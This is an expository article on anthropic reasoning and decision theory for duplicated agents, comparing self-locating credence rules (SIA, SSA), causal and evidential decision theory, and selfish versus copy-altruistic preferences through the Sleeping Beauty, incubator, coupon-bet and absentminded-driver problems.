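# Selfish and copy-altruistic preferences in decisions by duplicated agents

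## Copies, self-locating credences and kinds of preference

A duplicated agent is a decision-maker who could be any of several people, or at any of several moments in a single life, and cannot tell which. Each of these people or moments is called a copy. All the copies are in the same subjective situation, and they reason and choose alike. Philosophers and game theorists study such cases because rules of belief and choice that agree in ordinary life give different answers in them.

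What a copy should do depends on how likely it thinks it is to be each copy, whether it takes the other copies' matching choices into account when making its own, and whether it cares what those copies get. Most of the debate has been about the probabilities, but two agents who agree about every fact and probability may still pay different prices for the same bet because one cares more about the other copies' winnings.

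Philosophers disagree about how self-locating probabilities relate to an agent's preferences and choices. Some look for the probabilities that, under a given decision theory, lead to the acts the agent would have planned in advance. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, uses no probabilities about which copy the agent is and works from the agent's values instead. Others object that what a person wants has no bearing on what she should believe about where she is.

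### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

Most uncertainty is about what the world is like, but a person can also be unsure of her own place in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Since more facts about the world would not help them, Lewis described belief in terms of centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. A self-locating credence is a degree of belief about which individual one is and what time it is.

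The gods have no doubts about the world itself. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, described a case in which doubt about one's place and doubt about the world affect each other. In the now-standard version, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday however the coin lands, without telling her the day, and then send her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they don't wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this beforehand. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed tails. Elga points out that the problem arises even if no such drug exists, as long as the sleeper believes the story.

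In the incubator problem, which Armstrong takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine tosses a fair coin. It creates one person in a room if the coin lands heads, and two people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Everyone it creates knows these rules, but nobody knows which room she is in or how many rooms there are. Unlike Sleeping Beauty, these people are not put to sleep and do not exist before the coin toss.

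Forgetting and duplication raise the same question because they leave the agent with the same possibilities. In both cases, she could be the only awakening or copy after heads, the first after tails, or the second after tails. She can't tell which from her experience, since the drug erases Monday's memories in one case and the copies are in separate rooms in the other. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats both as imperfect recall, the game theorist's term for a player who lacks, at one decision point, information that she had at another. It groups the points a player cannot distinguish into an "information set", and the mathematics is the same whether those points occur at different times in one life or in several places at once. Its examples include a single program that many users run separately, which it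 models as one agent.

The Sleeping Beauty and incubator cases differ in ways that matter later. Beauty can plan for her wakings on Sunday, but no earlier person exists who could plan for the people in the incubator. Concern for the other copy is also less natural in the incubator. Armstrong thinks it isn't obvious that Monday's Beauty would give up a chocolate so that Tuesday's Beauty could have three, and even less obvious that someone would do this for a copy who had never been the same person as them.

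### Two rules for self-locating credence

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that an agent should keep the ordinary probabilities of worlds and then reason as if drawn at random from the observers in whichever world is actual. Heads and tails therefore each keep a probability of 1/2. The single copy in the heads world receives all of that world's 1/2, while the two copies in the tails world receive 1/4 each, so a copy's credence in tails is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. In general, the result also depends on who counts as an observer (the "reference class"), and this calculation counts only the copies.

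Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the agent reasons as if drawn at random from all the observers who might exist in her situation, across all the possible worlds. Each of the three positions belongs to a world of probability 1/2, so each gets the same weight. The three weights have to sum to 1, which makes each of them 1/3, and two of the three positions lie in the tails world. Credence in tails is 2/3. Put generally, if world *w* has ordinary probability P(*w*) and contains N(*w*) copies, then

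credence in *w* = P(*w*)N(*w*) ÷ the sum of P(*v*)N(*v*) over all worlds *v*.

The number of copies has a large effect on the credence in tails under SIA. If tails produced 999 copies and heads produced one, SIA would give tails a credence of 0.999, while SSA would leave it at 1/2.

Defenders of these answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem are called thirders and halfers, after the credence they give to heads. Halfers argue that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, so she learns nothing about the coin when she does, and her credence in heads should stay at one half.

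Elga defends the thirder's answer in two steps. First, if Beauty learns that the coin landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because the two days feel alike to her and the same facts about the world hold whichever day it is. Second, if she instead learns that it is Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely. The researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so they could just as well wait until that night to toss the coin, and she would then be considering a fair coin that nobody has yet tossed. Monday with heads, Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails are therefore equally likely, at 1/3 each.

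Each answer has a problem. On Elga's answer, Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although she has learned nothing that rules out any possible world, has suffered no cognitive lapse, and could have predicted on Sunday that it would fall. Elga accepts this and explains it by her new uncertainty about the day, which has become relevant to how the coin lands. On the halfer's answer, the problem arises when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Her credence in Monday was 3/4, made up of 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so by the usual rule of updating she should now be 2/3 confident that a fair coin, which may not have been tossed yet, will land heads. Some halfers give up the usual rule to avoid this.

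Armstrong observes that repeating the experiment does not settle the matter. A Beauty who always guesses "tails" will be right in about half of the experiments and at about two thirds of the wakings, so her success rate depends on whether we score her once per experiment or once per waking. A similar choice arises when the copies have money at stake, and there it is a choice about what to value.

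### The coupon bet and the other copy's choice

Armstrong turns the puzzle into a decision by having someone offer Beauty a coupon every time she wakes. The coupon costs £*x* and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. In the incubator, every person gets the same offer. Armstrong looks for the break-even price, the highest price the agent is willing to pay. He assumes that utility is linear in money, meaning that each extra pound is worth as much as the last, so that caution about risk does not affect the comparison.

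In the tails world, either both copies buy a coupon or neither does, because they choose alike. (If they choose randomly, they use the same odds but may get different results.) Beauty knows this, but the two main theories of rational choice differ on whether she may treat her own purchase as settling what the other copy buys.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause. Beauty's purchase does not affect a purchase in another room or on another day, so she compares buying with not buying while holding the other copy's choice fixed, even if she is certain that the copy will do as she does. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome given that she performs it. Beauty's buying is excellent evidence that the other copy also buys, so in the tails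 world she compares two purchases with none.

Tewolde and colleagues state the same contrast in terms of changing a strategy. When a causal reasoner considers a different act at one decision point, she assumes that she keeps to her old strategy at every other point, including those she cannot tell apart from this one. An evidential reasoner assumes that she makes the same change at every point in the same information set.

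*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* illustrates the difference with a bet. Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in tails, and at every waking she is offered a bet that wins $60 on heads and loses $40 on tails. If she reasons evidentially, she expects that if she bets now she will also bet at the other waking, and so lose $80 in total on tails. The bet is then worth ½ × $60 − ½ × $80 = −$10 to her, and she declines. If she reasons causally, she assumes that betting now has no effect on whether she loses $40 at the other waking, so she leaves that loss out of the comparison. The bet is then worth ½ × $60 − ½ × $40 = $10, and she accepts. The essay favours the causal answer.

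Both calculations use the same credence and rest on the assumption that Beauty cares about losing money on both days. The evidential sum includes the $80 figure only because of that assumption. If she cared only about her present waking, learning that the other copy was also betting would make no difference to her decision, because she would not win or lose anything from that copy's bet.

### What copies can want

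Identical agents can want different things. Armstrong's example is a pair of nationalists who live in different countries and both believe in "my country right or wrong". In a war between the two countries, they would want opposite outcomes. Their disagreement would be obvious if each replaced "my country" with the country's name. Copies can likewise describe their wishes in the same words and still disagree about which outcome is better, because "me" refers to a different agent for each of them.

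The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that utilities, like credences, can be self-locating. An agent may then assign values to centred worlds, each of which combines a world with a position in it, so two copies in the same world may value that world differently. Four kinds of preference cover most cases in the literature.

An indexically selfish copy cares only about what happens to herself. Armstrong sums up this attitude as "everything to me!" and notes that each copy would like the gains to go to her.

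A copy-altruist cares equally about what each of her copies gets, but she need not be generous to anyone else. Sleeping Beauty might refuse to share a chocolate bar with Cinderella but not mind whether she or a second Sleeping Beauty eats it. A total copy-altruist values the sum of what her copies get, while an average copy-altruist values that sum divided by the number of copies that exist.

Non-indexical preferences are about the state of the world, and an agent can state them without "I" or "my". Armstrong imagines an agent devoted to a single cause, such as making more paperclips, increasing shareholder value or awaiting the Messiah. Such an agent values winnings only as funds for the cause, so she does not care which copy contributes them.

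Suppose that every copy buys the coupon at price *x*. The outcomes then have these values, in pounds:

| Preference | Heads (one copy) | Tails (two copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-altruistic, total | −*x* | 2(1 − *x*) |
| Copy-altruistic, average | −*x* | 1 − *x* |
| Non-indexical, with all winnings going to the cause | −*x* | 2(1 − *x*) |
| Indexically selfish | −*x*, if the one copy is "me" | 1 − *x* |

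The selfish agent and the average copy-altruist have the same entry under tails for different reasons. If one copy received the whole 2(1 − *x*) and the other nothing, the average copy-altruist would value the outcome just as much, but its value to a selfish copy would depend on which of the two she was. The condition in the selfish row raises a further difficulty, because a selfish copy has to decide whether a heads world matters to her if the one person in it is exactly like her but is someone else. "Selfish" has two meanings that differ on this.

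Copy-altruists care about what happens to "my copies", but every copy means the same group by that phrase. The copies therefore rank outcomes alike, as agents with non-indexical preferences do. Only selfish copies are like nationalists from different countries, who each mean something different by "my country" and so can rank outcomes differently.

### The best advance plan

Comparing these combinations of credence, decision theory and preference requires a common standard of success. The usual one is the *ex ante* optimal strategy, the policy with the highest expected value judged before the copying, with ordinary probabilities. In the formal version that Tewolde and colleagues give, a strategy assigns a probability to each available act at every information set. Its expected value is the sum of the values of all possible endings, each multiplied by the probability of reaching it under that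 strategy, and a strategy is optimal if no other has a higher expected value. Self-locating credences play no part, because at the time of planning nobody is uncertain about which copy they are.

The plan has to give the same instruction to copies who cannot tell themselves apart, so randomising can help. Suppose two copies win a prize only if one goes left and the other goes right. A plan that names a direction always fails, while a plan that has each copy toss a coin succeeds half the time. Tewolde and colleagues note that a lone agent with perfect recall never has a strict reason to randomise. The coupon bet is simpler because a plan for it only needs to set a maximum price for buying.

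The best advance plan is a less straightforward standard for selfish agents. The formal definition gives each ending one value, so it can't represent two copies who disagree about how good that ending is. This isn't a problem for copy-altruists or agents with non-indexical preferences. But a selfish Beauty must first specify on Sunday whose gains she is planning for, and in the incubator case we have to imagine a planner who never existed.

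Researchers also disagree about whether a copy, once awake, has reason to follow the plan. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, argues that the best betting strategy is the same in advance and from the waking Beauty's own standpoint, but rejects the assumption that she should maximise the expected value of her bets. Abramowitz finds that, under a strategy that is optimal in the long run, a halfer is still vulnerable to a series of bets that together guarantee a loss, while a thirder is not. That result rests on a different aim from the one in the coupon bet, where money has linear utility and the agent maximises expected value.

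Armstrong points out that an evidential reasoner who uses SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal reasoner who uses SIA, so an observer who sees only what a copy pays for the coupon cannot infer her credence or her decision theory. Armstrong (2016), in *Anthropics*, had already complained that writers on these problems put too much weight on the probabilities and neglect whether the copies regard their acts as linked. The coupon's break-even price also depends on what the copies want, so it cannot be calculated from the credence and the decision theory alone.

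## Pairing credences with a decision theory to match the best advance plan

One way to choose between SIA and SSA for a given agent is to pick the one that, together with her decision theory, leads her to do what she would have planned before the copying. *Putting a Value on Beauty* (Briggs 2010) argues on these grounds that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. The right credence in tails would then depend on an agent's decision theory, even though that theory has no bearing on how the coin fell.

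The coupon bet is a simple test of this pairing. It shows that the pairing works for agents who care about their copies but not, in general, for agents who don't.

### Twelve break-even prices

The coupon costs £*x* and pays £1 on tails, when there are two copies of the agent instead of one. The agent's credence in tails, *p*, is 2/3 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA. She breaks even at the price where her expected gain from buying equals her expected loss.

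An indexically selfish copy gains 1 − *x* if the coin landed tails and loses *x* if it landed heads. If *p* is her credence in tails, she breaks even when *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*x*, so *x* = *p*. She therefore pays up to 2/3 under SIA and up to 1/2 under SSA. Causal and evidential reasoning give the same result because she doesn't care what any other copy wins.

A total copy-altruist cares about the other copy's winnings too. If she reasons causally, she holds the other copy's purchase fixed, so her own purchase adds only 1 − *x* to the total after tails. This gives the same equation as for the selfish copy, so the prices are again 2/3 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA. If she reasons evidentially, she expects two purchases after tails, worth 2(1 − *x*) together. The equation is then 2*p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*x*, so *x* = 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is 4/5 under SIA and 2/3 under SSA.

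For an average copy-altruist who reasons causally, buying after tails raises the average by only (1 − *x*)/2, because her gain is averaged over two copies. After heads she is the only copy, so her loss lowers the average by the full *x*. Her break-even price is therefore *x* = *p*/(2 − *p*), where *p* is her credence in tails. This is 1/2 under SIA and 1/3 under SSA. If she reasons evidentially, she expects both copies to buy after tails, which raises the average by 1 − *x*. Her break-even price then equals her credence in tails, which is 2/3 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA.

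An advance planner uses the ordinary probability of 1/2 for each side of the coin and knows that all the copies will act alike. For a total copy-altruist, the planner compares ½ × 2(1 − *x*) with ½*x* and sets the maximum price at 2/3. For an average copy-altruist, the planner compares ½(1 − *x*) with ½*x* and sets it at 1/2.

| Preference | CDT with SIA | CDT with SSA | EDT with SIA | EDT with SSA | Best advance plan |
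|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexically selfish | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | Depends on whose gains the planner counts |
| Copy-altruistic, total | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Copy-altruistic, average | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An agent with non-indexical preferences, whose winnings all go to one cause, is willing to pay the same prices as a total copy-altruist. For both kinds of copy-altruist, CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA match the best advance plan. CDT with SSA makes them pay too little, and EDT with SIA makes them willing to pay too much.

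### Counting the copies once

In terms of odds, an agent whose break-even price is 2/3 will risk up to £2 to win £1, so she gives tails twice as much weight as heads. In general, if she gives tails *W* times the weight of heads, her break-even price is *W*/(*W* + 1).

Now suppose that tails produces *N* copies and heads produces one. The coin is fair, so *W* starts at 1. Using SIA multiplies *W* by *N*, because the agent could be in any of *N* positions after tails. Evidential reasoning also multiplies *W* by *N* if she is a copy-altruist, because she expects all *N* copies to buy after tails. Caring about the average divides *W* by *N*.

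A planner who cares about the total counts *N* purchases after tails, so *W* = *N* and the right price is *N*/(*N* + 1). A causal reasoner who uses SIA reaches that price through her credence, and an evidential reasoner who uses SSA reaches it through the correlation between her choice and the other copies' choices. An evidential reasoner who uses SIA instead counts the copies twice, which raises her price to *N*²/(*N*² + 1). A causal reasoner who uses SSA doesn't count them, so she pays 1/2 for any *N*.

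With ten copies after tails, a total copy-altruist should pay at most about 91p for the coupon, but an evidential reasoner who uses SIA will pay up to 99p. At 95p, she calculates an expected gain of about 37p from buying, although the policy of buying at that price, judged in advance, has an expected loss of about 22p. A causal reasoner who uses SSA makes the opposite mistake. She refuses the coupon at 80p, although a policy of buying at that price would have an expected gain of 60p.

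Averaging divides the weight by *N* for both the planner and the copy, so the same two pairings remain correct. An evidential reasoner who uses SIA and cares about the average still double counts, and pays up to *N*/(*N* + 1), which would be the right price if she cared about the total. With CDT and SSA, an average copy-altruist pays at most 1/(*N* + 1), or about 9p for an even chance of £1 if tails produces ten copies.

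### What a price reveals about an agent's credence

Armstrong remarks that an evidential reasoner who uses SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal reasoner who uses SIA. In the coupon bet, this is true of copy-altruists but not of selfish agents, because the selfish evidential reasoner with SSA pays at most 1/2 for a coupon and the selfish causal reasoner with SIA pays up to 2/3.

A selfish copy's price is her credence in tails, so someone who knew she was selfish could learn from her bets whether she used SIA or SSA, but not whether she reasoned causally or evidentially. An observer who didn't know her preferences would learn much less. Prices of 2/3 and 1/2 each fit five of the twelve combinations in the table, while prices of 4/5 and 1/3 each fit only one.

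Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes an agent of this selfish kind, whom he calls a myopic Beauty. She receives her reward at once, in chocolate, and cares only about the very near future. If she knew that the researchers would wake her on both days but give her chocolate only on Tuesday, she would wake up hoping that it was Tuesday. Her choices at other wakings do not affect her present reward, so she can ignore them and any evidence about them. Her bets should therefore match her beliefs. But Conitzer doubts that such a case can teach us much more than asking about her beliefs directly would. Her bets reflect her credence but give no independent reason to think it correct.

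### Bets on any number of worlds

Briggs shows that the two successful pairings also agree in cases other than the coupon. As before, let P(*w*) be the ordinary probability of world *w* and N(*w*) the number of copies in it. Let X(*w*) be what a single bet pays in that world, with losses counted as negative. An agent bets at "thirder odds" if she accepts a bet exactly when the sum of P(*w*)N(*w*)X(*w*) over all worlds is positive.

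A causal reasoner who uses SIA has a credence in *w* proportional to P(*w*)N(*w*), and she counts only her own bet, which pays X(*w*). An evidential reasoner who uses SSA has a credence of only P(*w*), but she expects N(*w*) bets, which together pay N(*w*)X(*w*). Both therefore accept a bet when the sum of P(*w*)N(*w*)X(*w*) over all *w* is positive. This sum is the expected total winnings from a policy of betting, judged in advance, so both agents accept exactly the bets that a total copy-altruist would have planned to accept. Briggs uses this result to show that neither agent will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

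The proof assumes that an agent is certain to bet the same way at all the positions she cannot tell apart within a world. It also assumes that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about what she is betting on and causes no gains or losses apart from the payoff.

Valuing a world at N(*w*)X(*w*), as the evidential reasoner does, also requires an assumption about preferences. A selfish copy values the world at X(*w*), however many other copies are betting. If she reasons evidentially and uses SSA, she therefore accepts a bet when the sum of P(*w*)X(*w*) is positive, which Briggs calls betting at "halfer odds". The argument for the causal reasoner doesn't need this assumption, and it works for both selfish agents and total copy-altruists. Armstrong makes the general point that arguments for SIA from betting losses rest on unstated assumptions about how much the copies value one another.

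The halfers in this result keep a credence of 1/2 in heads even after learning that it is Monday, which Tewolde and colleagues call double halving. This matters if the researchers sell a coupon only to a copy who knows that it is Monday. One copy would receive the offer whether the coin landed heads or tails, so a total copy-altruist planning in advance would set a maximum price of 1/2. A halfer who updated in the usual way would have a credence of only 1/3 in tails after learning the day, and would pay at most 1/3. Neither causal nor evidential reasoning could correct this, because there is no second purchase for the evidential reasoner to count.

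Briggs finds the same pairing when the aim is accuracy instead of money. She measures inaccuracy with the Brier score, a standard measure of how far credences are from the truth. Expected inaccuracy can be defined in more than one way for an agent who may have several copies. Briggs argues that the definition best suited to causal decision theory favours thirders, while the one best suited to evidential decision theory favours halfers.

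### Decisions whose payoffs add up

Conitzer identifies a class of problems, wider than bets, in which a causal reasoner who uses SIA always matches the best advance plan. He calls these problems additive. In an additive problem, what Beauty does at one waking cannot change how often she wakes or what she knows at later wakings. Each act also adds an amount to her total payoff that doesn't depend on what she does at other wakings.

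His proof compares how the planner and the waking Beauty weigh each waking. The planner calculates the expected total by adding up what each waking contributes, weighted by the ordinary probability of the coin result that leads to it. A thirder's credence in being at a particular waking is proportional to that probability, so she gives the wakings the same relative weights as the planner and chooses the same act. A halfer divides her credence in each coin result among the wakings that follow it, so she gives too little weight to wakings that come in large groups.

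Conitzer illustrates the halfer's mistake with a choice between Left and Right at each waking. After heads, the agent wakes once, and Left pays 3 and Right nothing. After tails, the agent wakes twice, and each time Right pays 2 and Left nothing. Always choosing Right has an expected total of ½ × 4 = 2, compared with ½ × 3 = 1.5 for always choosing Left. A halfer who reasons causally compares ½ × 3 with ½ × 2 and chooses Left.

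With a small change to the payoffs, the evidential thirder departs from the best plan. If Left pays 5 after heads, always choosing Left becomes the better plan, with an expected total of 2.5, compared with 2 for always choosing Right. But an evidential thirder values Left at ⅓ × 5 = 5/3 and Right at ⅔ × 4 = 8/3, so she chooses Right. She does so because the two wakings after tails increase both her credence in tails and the payoff she expects there.

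Conitzer thinks the theorem counts somewhat in favour of thirding but does not settle the debate. A halfer can reply that Beauty, once awake, should maximise her expected payoff given her present beliefs and need not care what would have been best in advance. For a causal thirder in an additive problem, these two aims coincide. Halfers who hold their view for other reasons may be willing to accept that the aims can conflict.

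### When the best plan rewards the wrong credence

When a problem is not additive, matching the best plan can be a bad test of a credence. Conitzer shows this with a game called Three Awakenings, which has no coin toss. The researchers wake Beauty three times and erase her memory after each waking. Each time, she presses Left or Right. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times.

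Suppose Beauty reasons causally and is sure that she presses the same button at the other two wakings. If she presses Left at both, pressing Right now raises her payoff from $200 to $300. If she presses Right at both, pressing Right now raises it from nothing to $100. Pressing Right is better either way, so she does it every time and ends up with $100 instead of the $200 she would get by always pressing Left. This loss does not come from her credences, since everyone agrees that she should give each of the three days a probability of 1/3.

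In a second version, the researchers first toss a coin that has a 99% chance of landing heads. After heads they play the original game. After tails they also wake Beauty three times, but pay her $100 each time she presses Left. Halfers and thirders agree that her credence in heads should be 99%, because she wakes three times in either case. With that credence she presses Right, and her expected payoff is $99. If she mistakenly thought tails was 99% likely, she would always press Left, and her actual expected payoff would be $201. If we chose credences by whether they led her to follow the best plan, we would therefore choose the mistaken ones.

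A defender of evidential decision theory could instead take Three Awakenings as a reason to reject causal decision theory. An evidential reasoner expects her other choices to match her present one, so she compares $200 with $100 and presses Left. Conitzer acknowledges this and says that readers may draw that conclusion, although he does not draw it himself.

### The absentminded driver

A more general result from game theory applies even when the value of one act depends on the others. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduce it with the story of an absentminded driver in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*.

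The driver is in a bar, planning his route home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he takes neither, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The two intersections look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. Without randomising, he must do the same thing at both intersections, so his best plan is never to exit. If he can randomise, his best plan is to exit with probability 1/3 at each intersection, which has an expected payoff of 4/3.

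Suppose he adopts this plan and then reaches an intersection. He always reaches the first one and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so a thirder would say his credence in being at the first should be 3/5. If he also reasons causally, he assumes that he will exit with probability 1/3 at any other intersection, whatever he does now. Exiting then has an expected payoff of ⅗ × 0 + ⅖ × 4 = 8/5. Continuing yields an expected 2 if he is at the first intersection and 1 if he is at the second, so its expected payoff is ⅗ × 2 + ⅖ × 1, also 8/5. He is therefore indifferent and has no reason to abandon his plan.

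Other combinations of credences and decision theory make the driver want to change the plan. A halfer would have a credence of 2/3 in being at the first intersection. If he reasoned causally, he would value exiting at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so he would prefer to continue. The driver could instead keep the thirder's credences but assume that whatever rule he adopts now will also govern his choice at the next intersection. The only rule he could then follow without wanting to revise it is to exit with probability 5/9. Before he leaves the bar, that rule has an expected payoff of about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the best plan.

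Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, in every problem of this kind, a causal thirder who expects to follow the best advance plan never has a reason to depart from it. They also describe a losing bet that a causal halfer would accept. It pays $1.10 if the coin result leads to one waking, and loses $1 at each waking if the result leads to two. When she wakes, the halfer expects to gain 5 cents by accepting, but the policy of always accepting has an expected loss of 45 cents. Even so, they regard both rules for forming beliefs as reasonable and take no firm view about which is right.

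### Why a causal reasoner may still follow a worse plan

The theorem is consistent with Three Awakenings, where causal reasoning led Beauty to a worse result, because the theorem allows her to randomise. If she can, her best plan is to press Right with a probability of about 15% at each waking, which is worth about $221, rather than to press Left every time. A causal reasoner who expects to follow this plan at the other wakings finds the two buttons equally good, as the theorem requires. But the theorem guarantees only that the best plan is among those she could stick to. She could also stick to pressing Right every time, because if she expects to press Right at the other wakings, she should press Right now as well, and she then gets $100.

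Tewolde and colleagues show how these conditions are related, drawing on earlier work by Oesterheld and Conitzer. They call a strategy an equilibrium if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to change what she does at any information set she reaches. Every best advance plan is an equilibrium for an evidential reasoner who uses double halving. Every equilibrium for that reasoner is also an equilibrium for a causal reasoner who uses thirding. Neither statement is true in reverse.

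In their example, the player first chooses left, centre or right. Left takes her to a second point that she cannot tell from the first. If she goes right there, she reaches a choice between X and Y, where X yields 5. If she goes right at the start, she reaches a choice between X and Y where Y yields 1. Centre leads to a third such choice, where neither yields anything. She cannot tell these three choices apart. All other endings yield nothing.

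Suppose the player plans to choose centre and then X. A causal reasoner sees no way to improve on this plan, because to win 5 she would have to depart from it twice, going left once and then right, and she considers only one departure at a time. An evidential reasoner can do better by tossing a coin between left and right at both points, which gives her a one-in-four chance of winning 5, worth 5/4. But if an evidential reasoner plans to choose right and then Y, she receives 1 and also sees no way to improve. To do better, she would have to change her choices at two information sets, and she considers changing only one at a time.

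When there is only one information set, as in the coupon bet, the evidential reasoner who uses double halving cannot get stuck in this way. Her calculation is the same as the planner's, because she considers every policy open to the planner and uses the planner's probabilities. A causal thirder's calculation approximates the planner's only for small changes in policy. If all the copies become slightly more likely to choose an act, the effect on the expected value is roughly the sum of the effects of changing each copy's choice separately, and a thirder gives each position the right weight in that sum. For larger changes, how the copies' acts combine can also matter, and she ignores this. Tewolde and colleagues prove that her equilibria are exactly the strategies that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for an optimum. These include every local optimum, but also some strategies that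 are not locally optimal.

In some cases she may even follow the worst policy available. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a prisoner's dilemma between two twins in which one, Dorothea, thinks she may be a simulation of herself that helps determine the other twin's choice. With thirding and causal reasoning, Dorothea could settle on cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, her best policy. She could also settle on never cooperating, or on cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, the policy with the lowest expected payoff.

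This difficulty doesn't arise in the coupon bet because the bet is additive. The amount a purchase adds to the total doesn't depend on what the other copy does, and a causal reasoner who uses SIA has only one break-even price.

### Copies who can tell themselves apart

The evidential reasoner has a different difficulty, which can arise even in additive problems. Her pairing with SSA works because she counts the choices of every copy in her own situation and no others. But her choice can also be evidence about what an agent would do in a slightly different situation.

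Conitzer gives an example with a three-sided coin, which lands on heads, tails or its edge with equal probability. Beauty can wake in two kinds of situation, which she can tell apart. She wakes once in the first kind after heads, once in the second after tails, and once in each if the coin lands on its edge. In either situation, she chooses Left or Right, with the same payoffs. After heads or tails, Left pays 3 and Right pays nothing. After edge, Right pays 2 at each waking and Left pays nothing. The best plan is always to choose Left, which has an expected total of 2, compared with 4/3 for always choosing Right.

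When Beauty wakes in the first situation, she knows that the coin landed on heads or edge. Thirders give each a probability of 1/2, since she wakes in this situation once in either case, and double halfers agree. If she reasons evidentially, she will probably expect to make the same choice in the second situation, because the two are so alike. She then values Left at ½ × 3 = 1.5 and Right at ½ × 4 = 2, so she chooses Right in both situations. A causal reasoner values Right at only ½ × 2 = 1 and chooses Left. Some other halfers would have different credences, but Conitzer notes that every version of halfing he knows of gives 1/2 if Beauty also wakes once after heads and once after tails in a third situation, where she has no choice to make. Changing from halfing to thirding would not help her in that version. In a companion article, *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential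 decision theorists* (2015), Conitzer uses the same kind of link between choices to construct a set of bets that guarantees a loss for evidential halfers and thirders alike.

Small differences between copies also affect a halfer's credences. Briggs points out that irrelevant information can greatly change the credences required by the halfer's rule, but not those required by the thirder's. Suppose that each room in the incubator has walls of one of 100 colours, chosen at random, and that a copy sees red. A halfer of the kind Briggs describes must update on the fact that someone is in a red room, which has a probability of 1% after heads and 1.99% after tails. Her credence in tails therefore rises from 1/2 to almost 2/3, although the colour has nothing to do with the coin.

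The price she should then pay for the coupon depends on which copies she thinks her purchase is evidence about. If she thinks it is evidence only about copies who also see red, a total copy-altruist who reasons evidentially pays up to 2/3, which is still the price in the best plan. If she thinks a copy in a green room would also do as she does, she pays up to about 0.80. In that case, the extra copy affects both her credence and the number of purchases she expects, so her price under SSA is almost the same as that of an evidential reasoner who uses SIA.

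### One utility function for all the copies

All of these results assume that the copies agree about which outcomes are better. Piccione and Rubinstein study games in which a single payoff function covers every occasion on which the agent acts. They mention an older interpretation by the mathematician John Isbell, in which the decision-maker is an organisation of many agents who "have the same interests" and follow common instructions. Conitzer's theorem about additive problems concerns the total that Beauty receives over all her wakings.

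DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) gives two conditions for the result that pairs evidential reasoning with SSA. The agents who act as the decision-maker does must be exactly those who share her epistemic situation, which fails in the three-sided coin case. She must also care about their payoffs as much as her own, which a selfish agent doesn't. DiGiovanni concludes that even someone who accepts evidential decision theory and judges credences by whether they lead to the best advance plan doesn't always have a reason to prefer SSA.

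Cooper and colleagues require that an agent's self-locating credences not depend on her utility function, so in their framework selfish copies cannot adjust their credences to fit their preferences. Without that requirement, two evidential reasoners could need different credences to pay the same price. To stop buying the coupon at 2/3, a total copy-altruist has to use SSA and a selfish copy has to use SIA.

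## Anthropic decision theory: values in place of self-locating probabilities

If two agents need different credences to pay the same price for a coupon, one response is to leave those credences out of the decision. Armstrong does this in anthropic decision theory (ADT), which he set out in 2011 and revised in 2017. An agent who follows ADT uses the ordinary probabilities of worlds, her own values, and what she knows about which other agents will decide as she does, without needing a probability that she is one copy rather than another.

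### Why copying leaves the probability unsettled

Someone who gives tails a probability of 2/3 can explain that number by how often tails comes up, by how accurate her forecasts are, or by which bets would lose her money. These explanations all give the same probability for an agent without copies, but Armstrong argues that none of them determines a single probability for an agent who may have copies.

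Frequencies don't settle the matter, since we can count either wakings, two thirds of which follow tails, or experiments, only half of which do.

The same choice arises when we score the copies' accuracy. Suppose each copy states a credence *q* in tails and receives a penalty equal to the square of her error, which is (1 − *q*)² after tails and *q*² after heads. If we add up all the copies' penalties, the expected total is ½ × 2(1 − *q*)² + ½*q*², which is lowest when *q* = 2/3. If we average the penalties within each world, the expected average is ½(1 − *q*)² + ½*q*², which is lowest when *q* = 1/2. In a discussion of his essay *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong says that this is why he cannot make sense of a copy's probabilities without knowing how much she cares about the other copies' losses.

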